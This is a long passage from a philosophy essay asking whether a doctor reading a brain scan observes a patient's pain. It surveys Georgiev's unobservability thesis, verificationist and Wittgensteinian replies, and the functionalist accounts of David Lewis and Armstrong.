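Someone can understand a belief without being justified in holding it, as another of Jackson's examples shows. Suppose Mary heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds while she was in the room. After seeing a tomato, she thinks she knows what other people experience when they look at one. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising wildly from a single case. She must already understand the belief to worry about whether it is justified.

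If acquaintance is necessary for understanding, a doctor who had never felt pain could read the screen correctly every time without fully grasping what it meant. A doctor who had felt pain would not have this problem. Overgaard (2017), in *The Unobservability Thesis*, points out that whether something is observable depends on the observer. Bats can hear ultrasound, for example, but humans cannot without equipment. In the same way, pain might be observable to some doctors and not to others. Georgiev wants the stronger conclusion that only the person in pain can observe it.

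Georgiev's choice between an empty label and shorthand also leaves out the possibility of describing hearing through other experiences. The deaf observer has had many experiences, including seeing and being in pain, and can think of hearing as "an experience that people have when the air vibrates, and that they often enjoy at concerts". That description uses only ideas the observer already has, so it satisfies Russell's requirement that people build descriptions from things they are acquainted with. It also conveys more than a list of electrical impulses would. Georgiev accepts that people can communicate some of the order among experiences, for example that a sound is loud or unpleasant. So the deaf observer understands something about hearing, though less than a hearing person does. A doctor who has never felt pain but has felt nausea and fear has a similar partial understanding of pain.

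### Other observations need background knowledge too

Even if understanding "pain" requires acquaintance with it, the doctor may still have observed the pain. Every scientific observation depends on something the observer already knew. If that disqualified an observation, physicists would not be observing the sun's core with neutrinos either.

A critic might reply that only prior knowledge of the *thing observed* is a problem. But people can observe a thing without the knowledge needed to recognise it. The child who took Venus for an aeroplane still observed Venus. Likewise, if hearing is neural activity, the deaf observer may have observed the listener's hearing, in the wide sense.

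One of Overgaard's examples shows the critic's point better. Jack knows no geometry and is looking at a pentagonal object. In a sense he sees its shape, and a teacher can use what he sees to teach him what a pentagon is. No teacher could use the brain recording to teach the deaf observer what music sounds like. Physicists do not learn what a neutrino is by looking at argon atoms either, but they can learn it from a book. The deaf observer cannot learn what music sounds like from a book, so Georgiev is right that something unusual is missing in this case.

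### Observing a pain and having it

Georgiev sometimes seems to require more than this. As evidence that experiences are unobservable, he notes that people can watch someone else's brain without having that person's experiences. But observing something doesn't require having it or being in its state. A geologist can observe that a stone is hard without becoming hard. If observation did require this, people could observe only their own experiences.

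Neither a better scanner nor telepathy would help. Ayer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasted other minds with the past. Someone misses a historical event because they happen to live too late, but "it is not an accident that one is not someone else".

Saying that experiences are private and storms are public does not help the objection either. Velmans (1999), in *Intersubjective Science*, argues that everything people observe is in a sense private to each observer. Two people watching a storm each have only their own experience of it. If this does not stop them from observing the storm, then having separate experiences does not by itself stop a doctor from observing a patient's pain.

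Georgiev's mirror world depends on the same idea, because the people in it would form a single mind only if seeing an experience meant having it. If they merely saw a rose where someone's head should be, they would still need a bridge principle to infer that the person was experiencing a rose. Nagel similarly argued that if someone looked into his brain while he was admiring the *Mona Lisa* and found a tiny image of it there, they would have no reason to identify that image with his experience.

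Jackson's example of Fred suggests a more reasonable test. People who received Fred's visual system would learn what the extra colour is like without becoming Fred or having his experiences. Jackson stressed that his complaint was that other people do not know about a property of Fred's experience, not that they cannot be Fred. Georgiev could likewise require only that an observer know what pain is like, without having the patient's pain, and a doctor who has felt pain can pass that test.

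### The best answer

A defender of Georgiev can reply that the comparison with physics overlooks what is special about experience. Someone who knows too little chemistry to observe the Sun with neutrinos lacks knowledge of the equipment. But the deaf observer could know everything about the equipment and the brain and still not know what hearing is like, which is the very thing they are supposed to have observed.

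Nagel's comparison with lightning explains why this might matter. A Martian with no sense of sight could understand what lightning is as a physical event without ever knowing what a flash looks like to us, because the flash is only how lightning appears to creatures with eyes. Science often makes progress by setting such appearances aside and describing things in terms that other kinds of creature could understand. Doing this with pain would mean setting aside how it feels to the person in pain, and Nagel doubted that this would bring anyone closer to the real nature of the experience.

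This is a good answer, provided that how pain feels is part of what pain is. It explains why a Martian that had never felt pain might learn less from a brain scan than a blind Martian could learn about lightning. But it does not show that the doctor in the hospital has failed to observe anything. The doctor has felt pain, and so has the knowledge that the Martian lacks. Before the scan, the doctor did not know whether *this patient* was in pain. Similarly, already knowing what granite is does not prevent a geologist from observing it by drilling under a field.

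The answer matters more when the observer's own experience is a poor guide to the subject's. A doctor who has had only headaches may misjudge what nerve pain is like, and no human experience is clearly a good guide to what a bat's sonar is like. In such cases, the observer can establish that an experience is occurring and learn something about its causes and effects, while knowing little about how it feels. The acquaintance objection is therefore much more convincing as a limit on what some observers can learn than as a reason to deny that anyone ever observes another person's pain.

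### Unobservable does not mean nonphysical

Even if Georgiev were right that experiences are unobservable, they could still be physical. In *Why Isn't Consciousness Empirically Observable?*, Ellis criticises the usual versions of the Mary argument for assuming that everything physical is observable. Without that assumption, these versions allow that experience may be a physical process that outsiders cannot observe. Ellis thinks they show only that consciousness is not identical with anything observable.

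Ellis accepts that scientists observe many things indirectly, as when they read a thermometer and use theory to infer the temperature. The theory comes from earlier observations, so the temperature follows from observations alone. But a scientist who wants to know what a subject's experience is like has to think about what it would be like to be in a similar brain state. Ellis argues that this knowledge comes from introspection, and that the scientist could not get it by observing a brain, even their own.

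Ellis makes Georgiev's point more clearly but draws too strong a conclusion from it. Ellis argues that brain events are observable and consciousness is not, so they cannot be identical. But the thermometer comparison shows only that observing the brain does not reveal what an experience is like. Ellis has not ruled out that pain is a brain event, in which case someone who records that event has observed the pain but still has something to learn about it.

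Ellis also tries to explain how consciousness could be physical yet unobservable. A sound wave passing through a wooden door is not identical with the door, and the same wave could have passed through another material. Ellis thinks consciousness is similarly a process that the brain's physical parts carry out. Unlike a sound wave, it belongs to an organism that can replace or rearrange its parts to keep the process going, as a brain does when it recovers from a mild stroke. According to the summary in The Journal of Mind and Behavior (1999), Ellis then argues that all conscious attention depends on emotions, which an organism feels by producing them. To experience someone's consciousness directly, an observer would have to produce that person's emotions, and so would have to be that person. Nobody disputes that one person cannot *have* another's experience, and this argument may explain why.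 But it does not show that the doctor cannot observe the experience in some other way.

### Georgiev's quantum proposal

Georgiev offers a different explanation, based on quantum physics. The quantum state of a system fixes the probabilities of measurement results, but measuring the system changes its state, so nobody can determine an unknown state for certain this way. Georgiev proposes that a person's consciousness is the information in the quantum state of their brain, and is therefore unobservable. Surgeons and scanners can obtain only the results of measurements. He also uses Holevo's theorem, which implies that measurement can extract at most *n* bits of ordinary information from *n* qubits, the simplest quantum systems. He argues that this is why people can say some things about their experiences but not everything. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem*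 (Georgiev, 2020) examines the conditions under which a system reaches that limit. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (Georgiev, 2025) repeats that experiences are unobservable and incommunicable, and describes the brain as what a mind looks like from the outside. On this view, "pain" and "activation of certain neurons" can refer to the same experience, and all elementary particles have some elementary form of experience.

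The acquaintance objection does not depend on quantum physics. The deaf observer and the question of what "pain" means raise the same difficulty whatever physics applies to the brain. *Locating Consciousness* (2019) also holds, without appealing to quantum physics, that nobody would see pain in a brain at any magnification. Georgiev acknowledges that the unobservability of quantum states comes from the mathematics of the theory, while the unobservability of experience is something people notice in their dealings with each other. He links the two to make the physics consistent with experience, and allows that the approach may turn out to be incomplete.

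The proposal would not make the objection stronger, either. Holevo's theorem limits what anyone can extract from a brain, whether or not they have felt pain or heard music, so it cannot explain why a hearing observer understands the concert recording better than a deaf one. People can also observe a stone even though nobody can observe its quantum state.

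## Replies from public meaning: the Vienna Circle and Wittgenstein

Georgiev's argument assumes that "pain" gets its meaning from how pain feels. But people may teach and use the word by public standards. If so, a doctor who had never felt pain could mean the same thing by it as everyone else. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s, reached this conclusion through verificationism, the view that a statement's factual meaning is what would verify or confirm it. Ludwig Wittgenstein influenced the Circle, but his later argument starts from how people learn and use words for sensations.

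### An excited man and a wooden support

In *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932), Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, argued that every statement in psychology is about the physical state of a body. He compared "Mr. A is now excited" with "This wooden support is very firm." People judge the support by its colour and shape, and the man by his face, gestures or handwriting. They rely on a general rule, such as "people who look like this are usually excited", though they often seem to see his excitement directly. Further tests can prove either judgment wrong, so both statements go beyond what people have perceived so far.

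According to Carnap, the statement about the support describes the structure of the wood, which hardly bends under a light load. Similarly, he took the statement about Mr. A to describe a state of Mr. A's body, especially his central nervous system. The signs of that state include a fast pulse, rapid breathing, vehement and unsatisfactory answers to questions, and agitated movements.

Most psychologists of the time would have replied that excitement is something more than the bodily state it accompanies. Carnap compared this to claiming that a wooden support has a hidden power of firmness in addition to its structure, and that this power is present whenever the structure is, though no test can detect it. Physicists would dismiss that claim as mythology. Carnap thought the claim about excitement should be dismissed for the same reason, because "a sentence says no more than what is testable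 about it."

If Carnap was right, a doctor who has never felt pain can fully understand the phrase "in pain", because that doctor can carry out every relevant test. Carnap compared a psychologist who senses other people's moods to a tree frog that reacts to the weather. People can learn about the weather from the frog's behaviour, but not about the frog's soul. He expected psychology eventually to replace this kind of sensing with instruments, as a barometer replaces the frog. A scanner that decodes pain is roughly the kind of instrument he had in mind, so he would probably have welcomed it.

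The comparison with wood is persuasive only if there is no independent reason to think excitement involves more than firmness does. Most people think they have one, because they have been excited themselves.

### Two matchboxes

Carnap expected the objection that we can infer other people's feelings by analogy with our own. When we are angry, we feel anger as well as behaving angrily, so it seems reasonable to conclude that others who behave the same way feel it too. He replied that an argument from analogy works when its conclusion could be checked. Someone who finds matches in one box can infer that a similar box also contains matches, because they could open it and look. Nobody could check in this way for a feeling that was distinct from everything physical about another person.

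He also thought that "I am angry" misdescribes what people find in their own case, which is only "now anger". Suppose a calm observer has learned that anger occurs whenever their own body behaves in a certain way, and Mr. A's similar body is now behaving that way. The matching conclusion would be "anger occurs", which is false because the observer feels none. The premise contains no "I" that the observer could replace with "he".

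Carnap thought that asking Mr. A would not help. A sentence that means nothing to the listener does not gain a meaning when Mr. A utters it, just as it would not if it appeared in shining letters in the sky. Carnap treated a self-report as evidence about the speaker's body, much like a voltmeter reading, though often more informative.

Telepathy would not change the meaning of statements about other people's experience either. If someone woke at night and correctly sensed that a friend was afraid, "my friend is afraid" would mean the same as if they had learned it in the ordinary way, just as "the picture has fallen off the wall" means the same to a clairvoyant as to someone in the room. This point does not depend on verificationism, because people can learn the same fact in a new way.

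Most of the other replies assume that a claim nobody can test has no meaning. A critic can answer that a matchbox might contain matches even if nobody could ever open it.

Carnap's account of how children learn to talk about their feelings needs no such assumption. A tired child says "Now I am happy to be in bed" because the mother has said "Now you are happy to be in bed" on similar evenings. She could judge only by what she perceived, so the child learned the words from someone who relied on public signs. Carnap concluded that the words describe only a physical state. That does not follow, because the signs by which people learn a word may differ from the thing it refers to, as when doctors teach students to recognise a disease by the rash it causes.

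### A toothache and a piece of green paper

Carl Hempel, an associate of the Circle, gave a similar account in a 1935 article, *The Logical Analysis of Psychology*. He held that "Paul has a toothache" is an abbreviation for a set of tests. These include whether Paul weeps, whether he says that his tooth hurts when asked what is wrong, and whether a dentist finds a decayed tooth with exposed pulp. They also include whether his blood pressure and reactions change, and whether certain processes take place in his central nervous system. On this view, the statement is partly about brain activity, and a bridge principle only connects one test with others.

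Moritz Schlick, the Circle's founder, applied the same reasoning to the quality of experiences. His *Positivism and Realism* describes two people looking at a piece of green paper. They agree that it is yellower than the carpet, bluer than the billiard cloth and darker than a plant. One of them might still have the experience that the other would call red. One might even experience colours the way the other experiences musical notes. As long as both sets of experiences had the same internal order, the two people would never disagree about anything around them.

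Many philosophers accepted this possibility but thought it unlikely. Schlick said it was meaningless to claim that two people's experiences are alike in quality, beyond their place in this order. He compared the claim to Einstein's argument that "at the same time" has no meaning for distant events until someone specifies how to establish it. Schlick thought "the same experience" likewise needs a new definition when it applies to two people, and the only one he could find was that all their relevant reactions agree.

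The comparison with Einstein supports Schlick less than he needed. Einstein's treatment of time belonged to a theory that made successful predictions without absolute simultaneity. Schlick had no comparable theory of experience, only the general principle that a difference nobody could detect is not a real difference.

Georgiev quotes the Circle in support of the opposite conclusion. Carnap, Hans Hahn and Otto Neurath wrote in the Circle's 1929 manifesto that a scientific description can contain only the structure of things, and that physical optics, for example, includes only what a blind person could in principle understand. Georgiev considers this a good summary of why nobody can communicate what redness is like.

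But the manifesto also says that redness and pleasure, as people feel them, are experiences and not knowledge. Georgiev inserts the word "communicable" before "knowledge" when he quotes this sentence. He thinks people know what their experiences are like but cannot pass this knowledge on. The manifesto implies there is no such knowledge, only the experiences themselves. So the two sides agree about what people can communicate but disagree about whether anyone can know, or mean, anything more.

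### A robot with a swollen jaw

In *Experience and Meaning* (1934), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis agreed with the Circle that a meaningful statement needs some connection with possible experience, but he thought "verifiable" had two senses. It can mean that people can recognise what sort of experience would show the statement to be true, or that they can actually have that experience. Lewis argued that only the first sense matters for meaning. For example, nobody in 1934 could travel to the far side of the moon, but everyone understood the suggestion that there were mountains there.

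Lewis then imagined a robot that had a swollen jaw and behaved as if it had a toothache, but felt no pain. Whether other people are like this robot is a question of fact, even if nobody seriously doubts the answer. A verificationist can eliminate the question by defining pain as the swelling and the behaviour, but Lewis objected that this definition assumes the point in dispute.

Lewis also compared another person's toothache now with his own toothache tomorrow, neither of which he could verify at present. Dreading tomorrow's toothache may be unpleasant, but the dread is not the toothache. If it were, every event that people expected would already be happening. So people can think about a pain without feeling it. Lewis concluded that he could imagine another person's pain much as he imagined his own future pain, although he could never verify the other person's.

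Supporters of the wide sense of "observe" can use this comparison to show that knowing about a pain does not require having it. Critics can point out that Lewis explained the meaning of "another mind" by imagining a consciousness like his own in a body like his own. A doctor who had never felt pain could not imagine the patient's pain in that way.

### "I can feel only my pain"

In his reply, *Meaning and Verification* (1936), Schlick accepted part of this. He agreed that a statement can be meaningful before anyone verifies it. People can verify a prediction of toothache, for example, by waiting. He required only that verification be logically possible, meaning that someone could describe it without breaking the rules of the language. "Rivers flow uphill" passes this test although it is false.

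Schlick then examined the sentence "I can feel only my pain," which seems to explain why nobody can verify another person's pain. It could mean that the speaker feels pain only when one particular body is hurt, a fact that might have been otherwise. Following Wittgenstein, Schlick imagined someone who felt pain whenever a friend was hurt and tired whenever the friend took a long walk. This person could reasonably say, "I can feel somebody else's pain."

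Schlick answered that anyone who insists that any pain they feel is their own, wherever the injury is, has made "I can feel only my pain" true by definition. The word "my" would then add nothing to the sentence, because nothing could count as feeling "your" pain. In his view, experiences have no owner until people connect them with a particular body.

This helps answer Georgiev's point that watching someone's brain does not give the observer that person's experiences. If the observer cannot have them because of a rule about the word "my", that inability is not evidence of a defect in the scanner.

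But Lewis's robot is still a problem for Schlick. Someone who feels pain whenever a friend's foot is hurt has learned that a pain occurs, but not whether the friend also feels one. Lewis had already said that any verification he made would be his own experience, and so would not verify anyone else's. Schlick could deny that a further question remained, but only by relying on the principle that Lewis was challenging.

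Schlick also disagreed with Lewis about imagination. He thought people could speak meaningfully about creatures with perceptions entirely unlike human ones, as long as they could say what observations would lead them to believe in such creatures. Someone can talk about a friend's voice even when they can't recall how it sounds, which suggests that people can discuss a bat's sonar without imagining it.

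But the example of the voice does not quite fit the deaf observer, because someone who cannot recall a voice may still recognise it. Schlick held that defining a word ultimately requires showing a learner what it applies to. A teacher cannot show a deaf learner a sound in the ordinary way, but can show them vibrating strings and people's reactions to music. So even on Schlick's account, the deaf observer learns the word differently from a hearing person.

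### From verification to confirmation

The Circle's early principle turned out to be too strict for science as well. Even an ordinary statement about a physical object implies an unlimited number of predictions, and nobody can check them all. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) admitted that the earlier requirement had excluded some genuine scientific statements, and he replaced verification with "gradually increasing confirmation". According to *Logical Positivism*, a teaching text, A. J. Ayer similarly came to require only that some possible experience be relevant to whether a statement is true.

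Under the weaker requirement, "The patient is in pain" is clearly meaningful, because facial expressions, words and brain recordings can all provide evidence for or against it. But the weaker requirement also gives less support to the original reply to critics, because a statement that the evidence only partly confirms can have meaning beyond that evidence. So Carnap needed another reason to hold that "Mr. A is excited" means nothing beyond the public tests for it.

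Carnap also changed his account of psychological terms. In remarks added to a reprint of the 1932 paper, he said that scientific psychology should treat excitement as a theoretical concept, one that a theory introduces and that rules connect with observations without fully defining it. He still thought that the statement that Mr. A is excited was about Mr. A's physical state, but research now had to find out which state. Hempel likewise gave up the claim that tests exhaust the content of a psychological statement. On these revised views, the doctor's bridge principle is a hypothesis that evidence can support or undermine, as it would be for most neuroscientists.

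### People who never show pain

In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), Hilary Putnam attacked what was left of logical behaviourism, the view that talk about minds is really talk about actual or possible behaviour. He began with polio, which doctors first identified by its symptoms. When they discovered the virus, they concluded that some people with all the symptoms had never had polio. Putnam thought this showed that "polio" had always meant the disease that normally causes the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. In the same way, he argued, pain normally causes people to wince and say "ouch", but is distinct from that behaviour.

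Putnam then imagined a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They do not flinch, sweat or clench their fists, even in terrible agony. If someone asks, they may admit in a pleasant voice that they are in pain. After millions of years, their children are born already speaking the language and sharing the community's beliefs, so not even the infants cry. Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that these people could not feel pain.

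He brought out the absurdity by imagining that one of them gives up the community's ideals, starts to wince, and reports that the pains are no worse than before. A logical behaviourist who took this as proof that the whole species could feel pain would have to say that it would have been wrong to think so if this one member had not converted.

Putnam then described people who do not even talk about pain. *brains and behavior* (2002), an essay on his paper, notes that he then needed another way to distinguish them from people who feel nothing. He supposed that scientists discover waves coming from human brains and learn to decode them. The essay argues that the thought experiment would be meaningless without some such test, and requiring a test is itself close to verificationism.

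These imaginary people are in much the same position as the patient in the hospital, so Putnam's example supports the idea that brain activity could reveal pain that does not show in behaviour.

The super-spartan example is less effective against Hempel's version than against a theory that mentions only outward behaviour. Hempel included processes in the nervous system among his tests, and a super-spartan in agony could pass that test. But the comparison with polio applies to Hempel as well. If pain is a certain kind of brain activity, scientists had to discover this, as doctors had to discover the polio virus. The connection with brain activity was not part of what "pain" meant to people who knew nothing about neurons.

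### Does the principle pass its own test?

Critics also say that verificationism has no factual meaning by its own standard. It holds that a statement has factual meaning only if experience can confirm it, but no obvious experience would confirm that principle. Nor does the principle seem true by definition, as "all bachelors are unmarried" is.

Schlick wrote that his criterion was "no theory at all", only a description of how people give statements meaning in science and everyday life. But when he discussed the green paper, he conceded that most people find it very difficult to accept that comparing the quality of two people's experiences is meaningless. That suggests his description of how they use language is inaccurate. Carnap preferred to present such principles as proposals for a scientific language. A proposal can't be inaccurate, because it is neither true nor false, but a critic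 can reject it.

Verificationists therefore cannot establish that another person's pain is nothing more than what public tests reveal. But a weaker form of their demand for evidence is still useful. Someone who says that a decoder has missed the pain should be able to say how the decoder could have gone wrong, for example by detecting alarm instead. Schlick's point about structure also remains important, because people can compare many relations among their experiences even if they cannot compare the qualities themselves.

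### Wittgenstein's diary

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein criticized the idea of a private language without relying on the verification principle. The words of such a language refer to the speaker's own sensations, and nobody else could possibly understand it. A secret code is not private in this sense, because someone could translate it.

Wittgenstein imagined a person who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs. The diarist cannot define "S" in ordinary words, and no behaviour accompanies the sensation, so the diarist just concentrates on it and resolves to call it "S". A week later, another sensation occurs and the diarist writes "S" again. Only the diarist's memory could settle whether it is the same sensation, and whatever seems right will count as right. Wittgenstein concluded that it makes no sense to talk about being right in this case, so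 the diarist has not given "S" a meaning. He compared checking one such memory against another with buying several copies of a newspaper to make sure that its report is true.

Unlike "S", children learn the word "pain" from other people. When they hurt themselves and cry, adults teach them to say that it hurts. Carnap told a similar story about the child in bed, but he concluded that the child's words describe a physical state, whereas Wittgenstein suggested that they take the place of crying.

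Ayer objected in 1954 that every check ends with somebody recognising something. A person who asks a friend for confirmation still has to recognise the friend's words. Ayer saw no reason why people should trust their recognition of a voice if they cannot trust their recognition of a sensation without an outside check. Defenders of Wittgenstein reply that other people can correct a mistake about a voice. Philosophers still disagree, but either way Wittgenstein's argument concerns a word with no public connections. It counts against Georgiev's view only if he thinks private experience gives "pain" its whole meaning.

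Wittgenstein then imagined that the diarist discovers, using an instrument, that blood pressure rises whenever "S" seems the right thing to write. "S" now has a use, because the diarist can tell without the instrument that the pressure is rising. Wittgenstein thought it no longer mattered whether the diarist had identified the sensation correctly. This is harder to accept for pain, because a patient who says "this is the same pain as yesterday" seems to be making a claim that could be true or false, whatever the instrument shows.

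Elsewhere, Wittgenstein distinguished a criterion, which helps to fix what a word means, from a symptom, which we learn from experience goes with the thing the word names. Crying and complaining are criteria of pain, and a brain recording is a symptom. A follower of Wittgenstein might therefore say that a nurse can see that a screaming patient is in pain, while a doctor reading a brain scan has to infer it. So his view supports the claim that we can observe pain in behaviour more than the claim that we can observe it through a scanner.

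### The beetle in the box

In section 293 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person says they know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, things that keep changing, or nothing. Wittgenstein said that if these people had a use for the word "beetle", they would not be using it to name the thing in the box, because the contents would make no difference to how they used the word.

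Wittgenstein argued that if "pain" were the name of a private object in this way, the object would be irrelevant to the word's meaning. He therefore thought the word must work differently, but he did not deny that pains exist.

The example also allows a possibility that Georgiev leaves out. A doctor who has never felt pain can learn when to offer a painkiller, why people dread the dentist, how to spot someone who is pretending, and what follows if a hip hurts more than it did yesterday. For this doctor, the word "pain" would be neither an empty label nor shorthand for electrical impulses.

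Georgiev summarises Wittgenstein's argument differently. In his version, parents teach children words such as "seeing" by correcting their mistakes, which they could not do if experiences were inaccessible, so experiences must be accessible. He attributes this conclusion to Wittgenstein's trust in classical physics, but the passages in the *Investigations* are about how words get their meaning and do not depend on physics.

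He answers that people can share words for experiences that are only partly communicable, because they can connect their experiences with the situations that produce them. They all say "yellow" when they see a marigold, even if one person's yellow is unlike another's.

This is a good answer to the claim that private experiences would make shared words impossible. But it undermines Georgiev's own claim about "pain". If shared situations are enough for people to share the word "yellow", they should also give a doctor who has never felt pain some grasp of the word "pain".

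The beetle also differs from pain in that the contents of the boxes have no effect on what anyone does, while pain makes people limp, cry out and ask for help. Putnam accepted that nobody can teach "pain" by holding up a standard pain for comparison, and that the word's meaning is not a quality people know only from their own case. But he thought people could still experience what the word refers to. If pain causes the behaviour by which people learn the word, then pain helps to explain why the word has a use.

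### Denying that there is anything in the box

Some people conclude from the same privacy that there are no qualia, the felt qualities that experiences seem to have. They point out that people describe these qualities in words borrowed from the things that usually cause them. "Red", for instance, primarily describes things like tomatoes. If there are no words for the quality itself, the simplest explanation may be that no such quality exists.

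They also argue that a strong belief in qualia is not evidence that qualia exist. People once felt certain, wrongly, that space had to follow Euclid's geometry. Someone who misjudges the length of two lines in an optical illusion can measure them, but no measurement could correct a mistaken belief in qualia.

If this reply succeeded, a good pain decoder would leave out nothing about the patient's pain. But a lack of words is weak evidence that there is nothing to describe. People struggle to describe the smell of coffee without mentioning coffee, yet they can tell it from tea. The step from "nobody could test this belief" to "nobody should trust it" also revives verificationism, as a rule about belief rather than meaning.

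Georgiev's reply goes too far in the other direction. He reads the philosopher Daniel Dennett as saying that conscious minds do not exist, and objects that it would be irrational to accept arguments from a mind deluded about its own existence. But someone can deny that experiences have private qualities and still believe in minds, thoughts and the kind of pain that doctors treat. Wittgenstein took neither side, and wrote that a sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either".

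### Imagining a pain that one does not feel

In section 302 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein reverses the acquaintance objection. He remarks that imagining someone else's pain on the model of one's own is not so easy, because one would have to imagine a pain one does *not* feel on the model of a pain one does feel.

Suppose the doctor remembers having a sore hip and imagines a similar pain in the patient's hip. The doctor may only be imagining *feeling* a pain in another body, as happens in Schlick's imaginary world, where the doctor would be the one who suffered. The doctor needs the idea of a pain that the patient feels, and cannot get it by imagining the remembered pain in a different hip.

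If feeling pain gives people only the idea of their own pain, even a doctor who has felt pain lacks part of what it takes to understand what the screen shows. Wittgenstein thought the missing part came from how people respond to each other. For example, when someone's hand hurts, others comfort the person, not the hand. A doctor who had never felt pain could learn this as well as anyone.

One reply is that "pain" is a general idea from the start. Someone who has seen lemons only in their own kitchen can still think of a lemon next door, because being in that kitchen is not part of what makes something a lemon. Likewise, being felt by the doctor may not be part of what makes something a pain. Wittgenstein considered something similar in section 350, where a speaker says that another person in pain simply has the same thing that the speaker has often had. He compared this to explaining that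 "five o'clock on the sun" means the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock. The time of day depends on where the sun stands in the sky, so this explanation leaves unclear what would make it five o'clock on the sun.

Whether the reply works depends on whether pain is more like a lemon or the time of day. Lewis's toothache example gives some reason to choose the lemon, because people can think about pains they no longer feel or do not feel yet. But those pains are still their own, and people also need the idea that somebody else could be in pain. P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that people could think of experiences as their own only if they could also think of other people as having them. If he was right, nobody has to construct the idea of another person's pain from their own case alone.

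Even if section 302 succeeds, it shows only that having felt pain is not *enough* for understanding someone else's, whereas the acquaintance objection requires that it be *necessary*. A critic can therefore agree with Wittgenstein that the doctor needs the idea of another person who suffers, and add that the doctor also needs to know what suffering is like. A doctor who had never felt pain could have the idea of another person in pain and a working knowledge of the word, but would not know how pain feels. The public use of the word does not settle how much that knowledge adds.

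## The functionalist reply, and physicalists who accept acquaintance

A doctor who had never felt pain could still know what causes it and what it makes people do. For a functionalist, this is enough to grasp what pain is, because a mental state is whatever state has the right causes and effects. Carnap had also held that anyone could grasp the whole meaning of "pain", but only by denying that a sentence means more than people can test. Functionalists don't need that principle. They treat pain as a real inner state that explains wincing, as a virus explains a fever.

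Other physicalists also hold that pain is a state of the brain, but they agree with Georgiev that someone who has never felt pain lacks a concept that other people have.

### A detective and three suspects

David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, used a detective story to explain how people could define a word like "pain". (C. I. Lewis, who imagined the robot with a swollen jaw, was an earlier philosopher.) A detective tells the company in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but by the end they understand them as names for the three people who did all this.

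Suppose the listeners then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did exactly these things and that no other three people did. They have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. They draw this conclusion because it follows from what "X", "Y" and "Z" mean and what the three people did, not because it makes for a tidier theory.

Lewis thought that names of mental states work like "X", and that the story that gives them their meaning is common-sense psychology, the collection of platitudes about how stimuli, mental states and behaviour affect one another. He included only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows.

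### A small theory of pain

A very short version of that story might consist of four statements:

1. Injury usually causes pain.
2. Pain usually makes people wince, cry out or protect the injured part.
3. Pain usually makes people want it to stop.
4. Pain usually makes it hard to concentrate on anything else.

The next step is to replace "pain" with the variable *x*. The first statement becomes "Injury usually causes *x*", the second "*x* usually makes people wince, cry out or protect the injured part", and so on. Let T(*x*) stand for all four joined by "and". Putting "there is an *x* such that" in front gives a sentence that does not contain the word "pain":

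∃*x* T(*x*)

In English, there is a state that injury usually causes and that usually makes people wince, want it to stop and lose concentration. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. Lewis added that someone who gives a thing a name implies that only one thing fits the story, so the definition is:

pain = the *x* such that T(*x*)

Pain is whatever state fills this role.

"Want" and "concentrate" also name mental states, so the definition still relies on some psychology. Lewis's full method replaces each such word with its own variable and defines all the states together, as the detective introduces three suspects in one story. Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that this removes the mental terms from the definitions but keeps the terms for inputs and outputs, such as injuries and movements.

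Now suppose that neuroscientists find a state, N, that fills the role in human beings. Philosophers usually write "C-fibres firing" here, but that is only a placeholder. The doctor can then reason as follows:

1. Pain is the state that fills the pain role. (definition)
2. In humans, N is the state that fills the pain role. (neuroscience)
3. So in humans, pain is N.
4. The patient is in N. (the scan)
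5. So the patient is in pain.

The doctor's own pain does not appear in any of these lines. The definition is common knowledge, which the doctor can learn from other people, and the neuroscience comes from experiments on other people. The scan supplies the fourth line, and the other two follow by logic. The definition gives the word "pain" a meaning for this doctor, and since the definition does not mention the brain, the word is not shorthand for electrical impulses.

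The third line is a bridge principle that the doctor does not have to assume separately. This bears on the earlier difficulty that the recording would look the same if pain merely accompanied the neural activity. By Lewis's definition, a state that accompanied N but never made anyone wince would not be pain. A dualist could still say that N triggers a nonphysical state, which then causes the wincing. But this contradicts the second line and implies a gap in the chain from nerve to muscle, which physiologists could look for.

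The definition is harder to defend. Lewis borrowed from Wilfrid Sellars the story that a prehistoric genius introduced the names of mental states to explain how people behave. He admitted that the story is a myth, but called it a good one if the names mean what they would mean if it were true. He assumed that they do, as a working hypothesis he had not tested. The one piece of evidence he offered was that many philosophers have found behaviourism at least plausible. The platitudes also sound true by definition, since it would be odd to say that pain exists but that nearly everything people believe about its causes and effects is false.

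A critic can accept that evidence but reply that the platitudes may only help people identify the state that "pain" names, as a rash helps students recognise a disease. On this view, the state is pain because of how it feels.

Farah's patients on morphine, who say they still feel pain but mind it less, are an exception to the third statement in the small theory. The definition still works, because Lewis required only that most of the platitudes be true, and they describe what *usually* happens.

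### Armstrong's inner cause

David Armstrong had published a similar view in 1968. He defined a mental state as primarily a state of a person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour", a definition that *Materialism, Then and Now* (Godfrey-Smith, 2020) quotes and criticises. In some cases, the state is also apt to result from a certain sort of stimulus. Scientists then have to find out which states fit the definition. In a passage quoted in *A Materialist Fallacy of Mind* (1970), Armstrong says that anyone who accepts the definition should be almost as confident that mental states are brain states as that genes are DNA.

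The comparison with genes suggests how a doctor might observe the pain itself. Biologists first thought of a gene as whatever passes on a trait. When they discovered that DNA does this, they had found the gene, not something that accompanies it.

Armstrong's formula works less well for other mental states. Godfrey-Smith considers two people who both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland. The belief has no typical behaviour of its own, because what they do also depends on what they want and what else they believe. Even on a quiz show with a million dollars at stake, one of them may give the wrong answer because they suspect a trick or think the money would corrupt them. Lewis's method works better here because it defines beliefs, desires and other states together.

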